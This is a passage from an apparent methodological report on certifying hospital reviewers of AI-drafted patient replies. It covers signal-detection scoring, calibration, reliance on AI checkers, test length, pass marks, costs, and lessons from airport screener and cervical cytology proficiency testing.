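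The hospital can collect confidence ratings in a pilot and pool them to estimate the slope, since one person usually gives too few ratings. If the slope is close to 1, d′ is adequate. If it is clearly lower and the z values fall roughly on a straight line, d<sub>a</sub> is better. If they don't, the hospital can use the area under the curve drawn through the actual ratings, which doesn't depend on bell curves. For many candidates, the choice of measure will make little difference. d′ and A′ correlated at 0.75 or more in all of Hofer and Schwaninger's test conditions. The choice matters most when candidates differ as much in caution as A and B do.

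### Naming and correcting the flaw

A objects to four in ten sound drafts, so some of her hits may be accidental. *Beyond Accuracy* deals with this by counting "right-reason" hits, in which the checker names the requirement that the recommendation actually breaks. The AI models named it in 98% of their hits. The hospital shouldn't assume that people will match that rate without measuring it.

Suppose the test has 20 flawed drafts. A flags 18, names the flaw in 14 and corrects it properly in 12. Her ordinary hit rate is 90%, her right-reason hit rate is 70% and her correction rate is 60%. B's right-reason hit rate would also be 70% if he named every flaw he flagged. The hospital should calculate d′ from the ordinary flags and report the other two rates beside it. The bell-curve model compares how often a reviewer flags flawed drafts with how often they flag sound ones, and requiring a correct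 reason only for hits would count the two kinds of flag by different standards.

Which rate matters most depends on the reviewer's role. If a nurse's flag sends the draft to a physician, the physician may find the flaw even if the nurse named the wrong one. If she sends the reply herself, the patient's safety depends on her correction. In that case, the examiners should also check the edited drafts for new errors, including drafts that were sound before she edited them. Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies.

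### Weighting by severity

A fatal dose and a wrong clinic phone number count equally in the hit rate. The hospital can instead weight each flaw by severity. Suppose two of the 20 flaws are life-threatening and count for ten points each, six are moderate and count for three each, and 12 are minor and count for one each, for a total of 50 points. B misses six flaws, so his unweighted hit rate is 70% whichever six they are. If all six are minor, his weighted score is 44 out of 50, or 88%. If one is life-threatening and five are minor, it is 35 out of 50, or 70%.

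The weights are value judgements, so clinicians should agree on them before anyone takes the test. Heavy weights also make the score depend on very few drafts. B has just lost ten points for one unlucky miss. The hospital may prefer to leave the overall score unweighted and report how well reviewers catch life-threatening flaws separately, with enough such cases in the test to make that result reliable.

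### Does the reviewer know when she might be wrong?

Participants in the programming experiment were often confident in code that still contained a defect. To test whether a reviewer's confidence helps predict when she is wrong, the hospital can ask candidates for the probability that each draft is flawed and calculate a *Brier score*. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for a flawed draft, 0 for a sound one), so lower scores are better.

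In this example, both reviewers flag a draft when they think it is more likely than not to be flawed.

| Draft | Truth | Careful reviewer | Squared error | Certain reviewer | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flawed | 80% | 0.04 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | Flawed | 30% | 0.49 | 0% | 1 |
| 3 | Sound | 10% | 0.01 | 0% | 0 |
| 4 | Sound | 20% | 0.04 | 0% | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.145 | | 0.25 |

Both reviewers catch the first flaw, miss the second and raise no false alarms, so they have the same hit rate, false-alarm rate and d′. But the careful reviewer had some doubt about the second draft and might have asked for help. The certain reviewer scores 0.25, the same as someone who answers 50% every time. Candidates score best on average by giving their honest estimate, so they have no reason to exaggerate or hide their confidence.

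The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to separate flawed from sound drafts. *Calibration* means that stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so that about 30% of the drafts given a 30% chance of being flawed are flawed. To measure calibration separately, the hospital can group a candidate's answers by stated probability and count the flawed drafts in each group. A cruder check is to ask candidates at the end of the test how many answers they think they got right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) subtracts the actual number from this estimate, so a candidate who claims 36 and got 30 has overestimated herself by six.

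The AI models in *Beyond Accuracy* differed widely in how much less confident they were when they wrongly rejected a recommendation than when they rightly accepted one. One model's reported confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 for wrong rejections and 94.9 for right acceptances. Another's averaged 75.6 and 91.3. An employer could send the second model's low-confidence rejections to somebody else, but couldn't use the first model's confidence this way. The hospital can make the same comparison for each human candidate.

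A candidate who is well calibrated on the test may not be on the ward. If they have learned that about half the test drafts are flawed, their estimates of the chance that a draft is flawed will be far too high on a ward where only one in 50 is.

### Scores for using an AI checker's advice

If reviewers will have an AI checker at work, the hospital also needs to know whether they can tell when the checker's advice is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting incorrect AI advice over-reliance and rejecting correct AI advice under-reliance. A single figure for how often a reviewer follows the checker can't distinguish these two errors.

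Researchers often use a test with two steps. The reviewer first judges the draft alone, then sees the checker's verdict and can change her answer. When the two disagree about whether a draft is flawed, one of them must be right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts these disagreements into four outcomes and derives two scores from them:

| | Reviewer changes her answer | Reviewer keeps her answer | Score |
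|---|---|---|---|
| The checker is right | Correct AI reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Relative AI reliance: share of these cases in which she changes |
| The checker is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance | Relative self-reliance: share of these cases in which she keeps |

Suppose a nurse disagrees with the checker on 40 drafts. The checker is right about 25 of them, and she changes her answer on 20 of those, so her relative AI reliance is 80%. The checker is wrong about the other 15, and she keeps her answer on six, so her relative self-reliance is 40%. She ends up right on 26 of the 40 drafts. If she had always accepted the checker's answer, she would have been right on 25, so her judgement about when to trust it gained her only one draft.

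*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) also divides the rate of accepting right advice by the rate of accepting wrong advice. For the nurse, this is 80% divided by 60%, or 1.33. The two separate scores are more useful, because someone who accepted 40% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice would have the same ratio while ignoring most of the checker's help.

Signal detection theory applies here too. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes advice-taking in terms of a person's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and their general tendency to accept or reject it. The nurse's d′ is only 0.59 (z(80%) − z(60%)), and her c of −0.55 means she leans towards accepting. According to the paper, this leaning helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate. Her tendency should therefore be judged by whether the checker she will use is more accurate than she is.

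A reviewer can treat drafts differently after a warning without showing automation bias. Suppose the checker catches 80% of flawed drafts and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If 20 of 1,000 drafts are flawed, it flags 65 drafts, 16 of them flawed, and passes 935, four of them flawed. A flagged draft has about a one in four chance of being flawed, and a passed draft less than one in 200. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) concludes that a person with such an alert should use two criteria, requiring less evidence after a warning and more without one. Automation bias is overdoing this adjustment, for instance by barely reading a draft that the checker has passed.

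The two-step test leaves out drafts on which the reviewer and the checker make the same mistake. It also makes the reviewer form an opinion before seeing the advice, which she may not do at work. The hospital could instead show the draft and the verdict together, and compare her hit rate on flawed drafts that the checker passed with her hit rate on those it flagged. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) mentions another option, which is to compare the joint accuracy of person and AI with that of the person alone. That comparison shows whether the checker helps, but not what the reviewer does with wrong advice.

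### The case for treating oversight as signal detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that this theory suits human oversight in general. Laws and ethical guidelines call for effective oversight, which Langer and colleagues take to mean oversight that reliably reduces the risks of using AI. Oversight can hardly do that unless the overseer reliably detects errors. The researchers count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors, and propose studying how the task, the system and the person affect sensitivity and response bias (the criterion).

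Measuring sensitivity and criterion separately is useful because low sensitivity and an unsuitable criterion call for different remedies, and a count of misses can't distinguish them. If a nurse misses flaws because she can't tell a dangerous reply from a safe one, she may need training or better access to the record. If she has doubts but doesn't like to bother the physicians, training in pharmacology won't help much, but an explicit instruction to flag doubtful drafts might.

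d′ still doesn't explain why sensitivity is low. Gaube and colleagues, who also describe monitoring as signal detection, require that the relevant information be available, that the overseer notice it and that she interpret it correctly. A nurse may miss the warfarin because the medication list is on another system, because she skims it, or because she doesn't know about the interaction. All three lower her d′, and the hospital would have to look at her screen activity or ask her to explain her answers to tell them apart.

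People have already applied the theory to checking AI output. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2023) used it in two online experiments in which participants checked information extracted by an AI, and found that the information people received before and during the task significantly affected how well they detected errors. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, consider what such testing could do for the EU's AI Act. A checklist can confirm that a hospital has warned its staff about automation bias, while an empirical test can show whether the staff detect and override bad outputs. Langer and colleagues add that such tests need money and expertise, and that results from one setting may not carry over to another.

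### Where the theory fits less well

Signal detection needs a standard that divides sound cases from flawed ones. Arithmetic can show whether a dose is correct, but fairness is harder to judge. Langer, Baum and Schlicker say that researchers have to choose a standard before they can measure detection. Suppose the AI writes shorter explanations for patients whose messages contain spelling mistakes. One clinician may think this unfair because those patients learn less about their illness, while another may think short replies are easier for them to follow. A reviewer's d′ would depend on which clinician wrote the answer key. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that some definitions of fairness can't all hold at once, so more careful adjudication won't always settle such disagreements.

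Reviewers can be measured against a contested standard, provided the test states which standard it uses. *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026) notes that researchers have long discussed judgements of discrimination in terms of sensitivity and response bias, and takes a first step towards measuring both empirically.

Other work has no natural boundary between sound and flawed. A letter explaining a diagnosis can be clear, fairly clear or muddled. The hospital could have experts mark letters out of ten and call anything below five flawed, but a letter marked 4.9 would then count as flawed and one marked 5.1 as sound. Everybody's d′ would fall if the test contained many letters near the boundary, and rise if it contained only letters marked two or nine.

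The same happens with factual errors of varying plausibility, so d′ depends on the cases as well as the person. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that an AI model asked to check wrong answers it had not written had a d′ of 2.57 for the most plausible ones, 3.07 for easier ones and 5.08 for answers unrelated to the question. A d′ of 1.81 on the hospital's test can't be compared with 1.81 on another hospital's test unless the cases are equally hard.

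For work that varies by degree, the hospital can ask candidates to mark each letter, then measure how far their marks are from an expert panel's average. This avoids an arbitrary boundary between sound and flawed letters, but it rewards candidates for agreeing with the panel, even on matters of taste. The hospital could use signal detection to score how well candidates check a letter's doses, dates and citations, compare their marks for clarity with the panel's, and report the two results separately.

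Long documents are also difficult to score. If a 20-page report contains three serious flaws and the reviewer rejects it after finding one, she scores a hit, even though she might have missed the other two if the first had not been there. Asking her to judge each claim separately shows more about which flaws she catches. But the claims in one report often depend on the same source or calculation, so 60 of them reveal much less about her ability than 60 separate drafts would.

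## How many cases a test needs and where to set the pass mark

Suppose the hospital gives its clinicians ten drafts to judge and certifies anyone who gets at least nine right. A nurse who judges 80% of drafts correctly in the long run should probably fail this test, but luck could get her through. She can pass with one mistake or none. The single mistake could fall on any of the ten drafts, so her chance of passing is:

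10 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2 + 0.8¹⁰ = 0.268 + 0.107 = 0.376

She therefore passes about 38% of the time. For a colleague who is right 95% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.315 + 0.599 = 0.914, so the colleague fails about 9% of the time. This binomial calculation assumes that the drafts are equally hard and that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. A longer test with the same 90% pass mark leads to far fewer wrong passes and fails.

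| Cases | Right answers needed | Chance that the 80% reviewer passes | Chance that the 95% reviewer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 38% | 9% |
| 50 | 45 | 5% | 4% |
| 100 | 90 | 0.6% | 1% |

How far an employer can trust the certificate also depends on who takes the test. If 30 candidates are 95% reviewers and ten are 80% reviewers, about 12% of those who pass the ten-case test will be 80% reviewers. If the numbers are reversed, the share rises to about 55%.

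### The standard error of d′

A percentage of right answers mixes hits with false alarms, so the hospital also needs to know how precisely a test measures d′, a reviewer's ability to separate flawed drafts from sound ones. The usual approximation for the variance of d′ adds one term for the flawed cases and another for the sound ones:

Variance of d′ ≈ H(1 − H) / [N<sub>flawed</sub> × φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [N<sub>sound</sub> × φ(z(F))²]

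H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and φ is the height of the bell curve at the given point. The square root of the variance is the *standard error*, the typical distance between a measured d′ and the true one.

In the scoring example, reviewer A has 90% hits, 40% false alarms and a d′ of 1.53, while reviewer B has 70% hits, 10% false alarms and a d′ of 1.81. On a test with 50 flawed and 50 sound drafts, the variance of A's measured d′ is 0.058 + 0.032 and B's is 0.035 + 0.058, so each has a standard error of about 0.30. Their d′ values differ by only 0.27, so A would outscore B about one time in four, even though B is the better judge.

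| Flawed cases | Sound cases | A's standard error | B's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases. The gap between A and B would reach twice its standard error only after each had judged about 500 flawed and 500 sound drafts.

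Extra sound drafts help B more than extra flawed ones because his false alarms are rare. If he wrongly flags seven of 50 sound drafts instead of three, his d′ falls by 0.47, whereas going from 23 to 27 would lower it by only 0.20. Extra flawed drafts help A more because her hit rate is further from 50% than her false-alarm rate. Most employers will want reviewers with few false alarms, so a test should usually have more sound drafts than flawed ones. Gan and Gan give the example of people who catch half of the errors and wrongly flag 5% of sound cases. With 100 cases of each kind, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25, and raising the number of sound cases to 400 lowers it to 0.16.

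The formula is less accurate for good reviewers on short tests. Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, computed the exact spread of scores. (This Miller is a psychologist, not the medical educator who proposed the four levels.) For a true d′ of 2.5 and 64 cases of each kind, the standard error is about 0.32, while the formula gives 0.30. Many good reviewers will make no mistakes on a short test, so their scores depend on which correction is used for rates of 0% and 100%. To keep that choice from affecting the results, Miller advises at least 60 cases of each kind when d′ is below 2, and at least 100 to 200 when it is between 2 and 3.

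### Reliability and consistent decisions

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. It depends on both the standard error of each person's score and how much the candidates differ. Suppose the true d′ values of the hospital's clinicians have a standard deviation of 0.5. With a standard error of 0.30, reliability is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09), or about 0.74. If the clinicians were more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the same test would have a reliability of 0.50.

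The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of a test that is k times as long as one with reliability r:

New reliability = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Doubling the 100-case test would raise its reliability from 0.74 to 0.85. Reaching 0.90 would take about 324 cases, or 900 for the group whose members are more alike. The formula behind these estimates assumes that the added cases measure the same ability as the old ones. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data as a measure of screening performance* that it fitted airport screeners' results well. They consider a reliability of 0.7 enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. When a result has consequences for the person tested, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

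A reliability figure also depends on what counts as repeating the test. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) explains that a common statistic calculated from one sitting ignores differences between occasions, so it will probably make the test look more reliable than it is. For example, a nurse may do worse after a night shift than she would have done the day before. To measure this effect, the hospital would need to test some people twice, on different days and with different drafts.

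For a certificate, consistent pass or fail decisions matter more than precise scores for every candidate. The main American testing standards take this view, according to *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (2025). If the 80% reviewer took two versions of the ten-case test, she would get the same result on both only 53% of the time. But a candidate far from the pass mark will usually get the same result on both versions, even if the test is fairly imprecise.

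A hospital with 40 candidates will struggle to estimate any of these figures well. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* acknowledges that neither old nor new methods solve this problem for small programmes. It suggests that until these programmes have enough data, they could at least show that they test each important topic several times. For example, the hospital could include 20 flawed drafts for each of five kinds of error. That would be a good argument that the test covers the job, but would not show how many people it misclassifies.

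### Expert judgement of the cases

*Standard Setting Overview for Credentialing Programs* (Fabrey, Dwyer and colleagues, 2018) reports that most certifying bodies set the pass mark with some version of the Angoff method. A panel of experts first agrees on what a barely qualified candidate can do. Each expert then estimates the chance that such a candidate would answer each question correctly. After practising on a few questions, the experts rate the rest alone, discuss the ones they disagree on most, and may revise their ratings. The average becomes the recommended pass mark.

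On a detection test, the hospital should average the panel's estimates for flawed and sound drafts separately. If the panel thinks a barely qualified nurse would catch 80% of the flawed drafts and approve 90% of the sound ones, her d′ would be 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.12.

Fabrey and colleagues warn that experts may rate a question as easier when they already know the answer. This is a particular problem for this test because a missing warning about chest pain seems obvious once somebody has pointed it out. The hospital should therefore have the panel review the drafts without the answer cards before rating them. It can then show the panel how often clinicians in a pilot caught each flaw. The pilot results are worth showing because the physicians in the German study of AI answers barely agreed on which questions were hard. But if the panel copies those results, the pass mark will reflect how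 well clinicians perform now rather than how well they need to perform.

### Contrasting groups

The hospital could instead use the contrasting-groups method. It would sort clinicians into qualified and unqualified reviewers using evidence other than the test, give both groups the test, and choose the pass mark that misclassifies the fewest people. If the qualified group averaged a d′ of 2.6 and an equally large unqualified group averaged 1.6, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best pass mark would be 2.1, which would still misclassify about 16% of each group.

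Fabrey and colleagues say that certifying bodies rarely use such methods because they seldom have good independent evidence of who is qualified. The hospital has the same difficulty because it doesn't already know which nurses catch flawed drafts at work, which is partly why it needs a test. Seniority is a poor substitute, since senior radiologists in the Wenzhou study found no more errors overall than junior ones. The method would become more useful if the hospital later collected good evidence of who catches flawed drafts at work.

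### Working back from the duty

Neither method begins with what patients need. The hospital could decide how many flaws it can tolerate and calculate the d′ that this requires. Gan and Gan show how to do this for people who must check work when an automated checker has failed. If reviewers must catch 90% of flaws and wrongly flag no more than 5% of sound drafts, then:

d′ = z(90%) + z(95%) = 1.28 + 1.645 = 2.93

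If 20 of 1,000 drafts are flawed, such a reviewer would miss two flaws and raise 49 false alarms, which would take about four hours to clear at five minutes each. Neither A nor B comes close to this standard. It may be within human ability, because the junior radiologists in Wenzhou found 80% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 1% (a d′ of roughly 3.2), although they were looking for a different kind of error.

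The hospital can choose a lower standard if it is willing to spend more staff time. A reviewer with a d′ of 2.12, the figure from the Angoff example, could also catch 90% of flaws if she wrongly flagged 20% of sound drafts. Clearing the resulting 196 false alarms per 1,000 drafts would take more than 16 hours. The hospital might accept this if it can find few reviewers who reach a d′ of 2.93.

A d′ of 2.93 doesn't guarantee 90% detection. A very cautious flagger with that score might raise false alarms on 0.5% of sound drafts and catch 64% of flawed ones. ETS, a large testing organisation, advises considering whether to use compensatory or conjunctive scoring when setting a pass mark. Compensatory scoring lets a strong result in one area make up for a weak one in another, as when few false alarms offset many missed flaws in d′, while conjunctive scoring requires candidates to meet each requirement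 separately. The hospital could combine the two by requiring a d′ of at least 2.93 and a hit rate of at least 80%.

Working back from the duty is the best of the three methods for this purpose, because the hospital can explain what its pass mark means for patients. But the calculation holds only if the test drafts are as hard as those at work and reviewers are as ready to flag drafts in the test as they are at work. Gan and Gan describe their measurements as a proposal, not a validated certification standard.

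The hospital should also check whether the mark is practical. One way is the Hofstee method, in which experts give the lowest and highest pass marks and pass rates they would accept. If nobody in the pilot reaches 2.93, the hospital has to improve its training, give reviewers a better checker, accept more false alarms or lower the mark. If it lowers the mark, it should say how many more flaws it expects to reach patients. Fabrey and colleagues stress that the final choice is a policy decision and not the result of a calculation.

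### The costs of wrong passes and wrong fails

Someone whose true ability is exactly at the pass mark has about an even chance of passing, however long the test is. If the hospital raises the mark, wrong passes become rarer but wrong fails become more common, and lowering it has the opposite effect. A wrong pass puts patients at risk, and a wrong fail could too, because it denies a capable nurse the role and leaves the remaining reviewers with more drafts to check.

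If the hospital considers a wrong pass four times as bad as a wrong fail, it should certify a candidate only if it is at least 80% sure that she meets the standard. If the test has a standard error of 0.23 and the hospital has no other information about her, the pass mark should be 0.84 standard errors above 2.93, at about 3.12. If a pharmacist rechecks every reply about medicines, a wrong pass does less harm, so the case for the higher mark is weaker.

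### Retakes and adaptive tests

As with ISACA's exam, retakes give weak candidates more chances to pass by luck. If the 80% reviewer learns nothing between attempts, her chance of passing the ten-case test rises from 38% to 76% over three attempts. The hospital should still allow retakes, since capable people sometimes fail and others improve with training. It can reduce the risk of passing weak candidates by using a longer test, requiring training after a fail and using new drafts for every retake. A candidate who has seen the flawed draft in a matched pair shouldn't get the sound one later.

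The new drafts may be easier or harder than the old ones. Testing experts adjust for this by *equating*, which uses candidates' results to find equivalent pass marks on two versions of a test. Fabrey and colleagues cite a study in which equating with as few as 25 people kept the standard more consistent than having a panel set a new pass mark.

An adaptive test could reduce the number of drafts each candidate judges. Usually, software estimates the candidate's ability as she works and chooses questions to match. This requires good estimates of how hard each draft is, and a hospital with 40 candidates won't have them. Candidates might also learn to use the software's response to their last answer to guess whether the next draft is flawed. It would be simpler to vary only the test's length. The hospital would give everyone the same first part, stop if the result was clear, and test borderline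 candidates further.

### Fairness between groups of candidates

Employers in the United States commonly compare pass rates using the 80% rule, under which a test may have a discriminatory effect if one group's pass rate is less than 80% of the majority group's. Suppose 24 of 30 candidates in the majority group pass, and 6 of 10 in another group. The pass rates are 80% and 60%, a ratio of 75%. One more pass in the smaller group would raise the ratio to 87.5%. With so few people, the hospital should treat a low ratio as a reason to look more closely, not as proof of bias.

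Calling the certificate voluntary might not protect the hospital in court. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* describes *Gulino v. Board of Education*, a long-running New York case about a teachers' certification exam. The court treated the exam as an employment test because teachers had to pass it to keep their posts. It rejected the exam partly because its makers had not begun by analysing what teachers do, had tried out questions on college students, and had set a pass mark without defining minimum competence. The hospital can avoid these mistakes by recording what reviewers do, piloting the drafts on working clinicians, and writing down the reasons for its pass mark.

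If pass rates differ between groups, the hospital should compare hit rates and false-alarm rates separately, because one group may be more reluctant to flag. It should also give all groups tests of the same length. Miller simulated 5,000 experiments in which everyone had the same true d′, but half took a test with 20 cases of each kind and half took one with 80. The short-test group appeared significantly better in 8.8% of the experiments, when chance alone should have produced about 2.5%.

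Extra time for candidates with disabilities raises the question of whether speed is part of the skill. One court upheld a decision to give a law candidate with a reading disability one and a half times the usual time instead of double, after a member of the licensing board testified that lawyers need to work under time pressure. If a hospital's reviewers can take longer over a draft without delaying urgent care, the hospital has little reason to refuse extra time on the test.

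### A costed test plan for the hospital

The following plan is for 40 candidates. Its prices, working times and numbers of retakes are assumptions that a pilot would have to check.

Every candidate first judges 50 flawed and 100 sound drafts. At two minutes each, this takes five hours, split over two days. Candidates with a d′ above 3.4 pass, and those below 2.4 fail. The rest judge a second set of the same size and mix over two more days, and they pass if their d′ across both sets is at least 2.93. To pass at either stage, a candidate must also catch at least 80% of the flawed drafts they have seen. For a reviewer exactly at the standard of 90% hits and 5% false alarms, the standard error of d′ is about 0.32 after the first set and 0.23 after both.

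The table compares this with giving everyone only the first part and setting the pass mark at 2.93. The figures come from the approximate formula, so the true error rates are probably somewhat higher.

| Reviewer | True d′ | Wrong result with the first part only | Wrong result under the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 85%, wrongly flags 7% | 2.51 | Passes about 8% of the time | Passes about 2% of the time |
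| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 3% | 3.53 | Fails about 6% of the time | Fails about 2% of the time |

The hospital needs two versions of the test so that people who fail can try again, which means 200 flawed and 400 sound drafts in total. The plan allows an hour and a half of clinicians' time to prepare and adjudicate each flawed draft and 45 minutes for each sound one. In the pilot, 25 clinicians from other hospitals each judge half of each version, which also provides the data for equating scores on the two versions.

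| Item | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing and adjudicating 600 drafts | 600 | $60,000 |
| Pilot with 25 clinicians, ten hours each | 250 | $25,000 |
| Pass-mark panel of eight clinicians, six hours each | 48 | $4,800 |
| Testing expert, at $150 an hour | 100 | $15,000 |
| First part, 40 candidates | 200 | $20,000 |
| Second part, 20 candidates | 100 | $10,000 |
| Ten retakes, averaging seven and a half hours | 75 | $7,500 |
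| Total, with clinicians' time at $100 an hour | 1,373 | $142,300 |

This comes to about $3,560 per candidate, and almost three quarters of it pays for work the hospital must do before it tests anyone. If ten hospitals of the same size shared that work, the cost would fall to about $1,200 per candidate. This is a strong argument for having an outside body build and run the test, with each hospital adding a short test of its own rules. A hospital that can't share the cost could use only the first part and describe the result as provisional, then keep checking a sample of each new reviewer's approved replies.

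## What professions that already test detection have found

A hospital that pays for a detection test will want to know whether people who do well on it also catch more errors at work. Airports have data on a similar question because they measure baggage screeners in three ways. Screeners take a certification test, they look for fake threats that software plants among X-ray images of real bags, and testers occasionally try to smuggle a real object past them. Searching an image is very different from checking a reply to a patient, so it is safer for a hospital to copy these methods than to assume it would get similar results.

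### The airport screener's certificate

EU law is much more precise about security screeners than about people who oversee AI. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* sets out certification rules that have applied since January 2026. Screeners who operate X-ray equipment must pass a theory test or interview, a practical test, and a standardised image interpretation test. The images must vary in difficulty and cover every category of prohibited article relevant to the job.

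Screeners repeat the theory and image tests when they renew their certificates. National authorities can replace the practical test with an evaluation of the screener's performance at work. Screeners who don't complete the renewal within a reasonable time, normally three months at most, lose the right to do the job. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) amended other security rules but did not change these tests.

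The regulation doesn't set a number of images or a pass mark, so test makers have some freedom. CASRA's *Competency assessment test for X-ray screeners* describes a commercial test with prohibited items in half of its images. The test has separate editions for cabin bags, hold baggage, cargo and mail, presumably because someone good at finding knives in handbags may not be good at finding bombs in parcels. The hospital might likewise need one test for replies to patients and another for discharge summaries. CASRA reports a reliability above 0.85, but it sells the test, and its brochure doesn't describe the people whose results produced that figure.

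The hospital could also copy the rule on who runs the test. An outside body that certifies screeners must be independent of the companies that employ them and the instructors who train them. Instructors may give the practical test, but only if the authority approves its content and evaluates the results. A hospital that urgently needs 30 reviewers has an incentive to pass people who aren't good enough, which is a good reason to have someone else mark the test.

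### Threats planted among real bags

Many airports keep testing screeners after they are certified, using *threat image projection*. In one version, the software inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. In another, it shows a complete image of a bag that isn't there.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), as it stood in January 2020, regulated the use of planted threat images. The system could not signal that a planted image was coming, and the threats had to appear in varying positions. Afterwards it had to notify the screener whether they had caught or missed the threat and show the image again. It also had to notify screeners when they raised an alarm with no planted image present. Airports had to be able to store each screener's results for at least 12 months, and complete bag images were not supposed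 to be shown to the same screener again within 12 months.

Buser and colleagues analysed four years of results from 728 screeners at one European airport, covering 1,199,838 planted threat images. Software inserted these into the images of 2.9% of the bags. Screeners who suspected a threat pressed a button and learned at once whether it was planted. If it was, they examined the bag again without the planted image to check its real contents.

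The researchers estimated reliability by repeatedly splitting each screener's results into random halves and checking whether the same people did well in both. The table shows how many planted images each screener had to judge within six months for the results to reach a given reliability. Reaching it took the fewest images in the first half-year and the most in the last.

| Reliability | First half-year | Last half-year | Average of all eight |
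|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 481 |

The average screener saw 345 planted images in six months, which would have been too few for a reliability of 0.9 in any period. In the last half-year, no screener saw the 728 needed. Even an airport with a constant stream of bags therefore struggled to measure individuals as precisely as testing experts would like before a result affects someone's job.

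The number needed doubled because of a *ceiling effect*. The average hit rate rose over the four years until it passed 90%, and screeners near the top of the scale had little room to differ. Their individual scores became more precise, but the differences between people shrank faster, so reliability fell. Screeners may have become better at finding threats, or they may have got used to the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, so screeners had plenty of time to learn the rest. Buser and colleagues could not tell which had happened. They recommend replacing more of the easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%, and a hospital could apply the same rule to planted drafts.

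*Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005), an earlier study, also suggests that a test's difficulty affects how reliably it measures individuals. It covered 333 cabin baggage screeners and 74 hold baggage screeners. The cabin screeners found nearly all the planted threats, and the correlation between their hit rates in different periods never exceeded 0.58, even with months of data. The hold baggage screeners had harder images, and the correlation between their results on odd and even days was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six.

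Difficulty may not be the only reason for the gap. The hold baggage system used complete images of bags, so each bomb always appeared in the same place in the same bag. In the cabin system, the same bomb could appear behind a laptop for one screener and in an empty corner for another.

Complete images also make it possible to measure false alarms, because they can show harmless bags. Half of the images in the hold baggage study did, which gave each screener a proper false-alarm rate. Neither the cabin study nor the one by Buser and colleagues could measure this, because a screener who stops a real bag with no planted threat may have found a real threat or a bottle of liquid over the permitted size. However, complete images usually don't work for cabin screeners, who sit beside the passengers and can see which bags go into the machine.

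### Covert tests with real objects

Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners judged about a third of an airport's planted cabin baggage images to be unrealistic. A screener could therefore score well by spotting bad editing.

To find out whether the scores meant more than that, the researchers compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited objects through the checkpoint in their baggage. Screeners found the object in 79% of the tests. Those who did better on planted images also did better on the covert tests. An increase of one standard deviation in the hit rate on planted images multiplied the odds of passing by 1.46 according to the paper's table of results, or by 1.48 according to its text.

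Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At 79% they are about 3.8 to 1, and multiplying by 1.46 gives 5.5 to 1, or 85%, for a screener one standard deviation above average. A screener one standard deviation below average would pass about 72% of the time. This 13-point gap is large enough to matter, but an airport would be unwise to treat a good score as a guarantee.

Detection depended more on the object than on the screener. The model's figures imply that an average screener at the baseline checkpoint would find a gun 82% of the time in the easiest grade of test and 35% in the hardest. These figures may exaggerate the gap because the airport's staff reviewed each test's difficulty afterward, when they could have known the result.

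Scores on planted images and covert tests may be linked because both count only hits, so someone who stops a lot of bags will do well on both. Hofer and Schwaninger found that screeners do differ in this way, stopping between 0% and 19% of bags that had no planted threat. The covert tests therefore show that scores on planted images help predict who will find a real object, but not that they measure sensitivity.

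The study also used planted images from both before and up to half a year after each covert test, so it did not strictly forecast anything. It covered only one airport. Buser and colleagues cite earlier work that found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another. Two of the researchers belong to CASRA, which sells screener tests, though the team declared no competing interests.

Covert tests provide very little information about any one person. Screeners in the study averaged about two and a half tests each over four years, and someone who finds 79% of objects would fail at least one of two tests 38% of the time. Covert tests are mainly useful for checking whether the cheaper measure works, and the hospital could use a small number of very realistic cases in the same way.

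Buser and colleagues still advise airports to keep covert tests, because these also test manual searches and remind screeners that real threats exist. A screener who has only seen planted threats may assume a bag is harmless once the system reports that nothing was planted in it.

### Cervical cytology and the ten-slide test

US law requires people who examine cervical smears for signs of cancer to take a proficiency test. The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 called for both announced and unannounced testing, under normal working conditions where practicable. The 1992 regulations require something more like an exam. Once a year, each person has two hours to sort ten glass slides into four categories, from unusable to high-grade abnormality or cancer. The pass mark is 90%.

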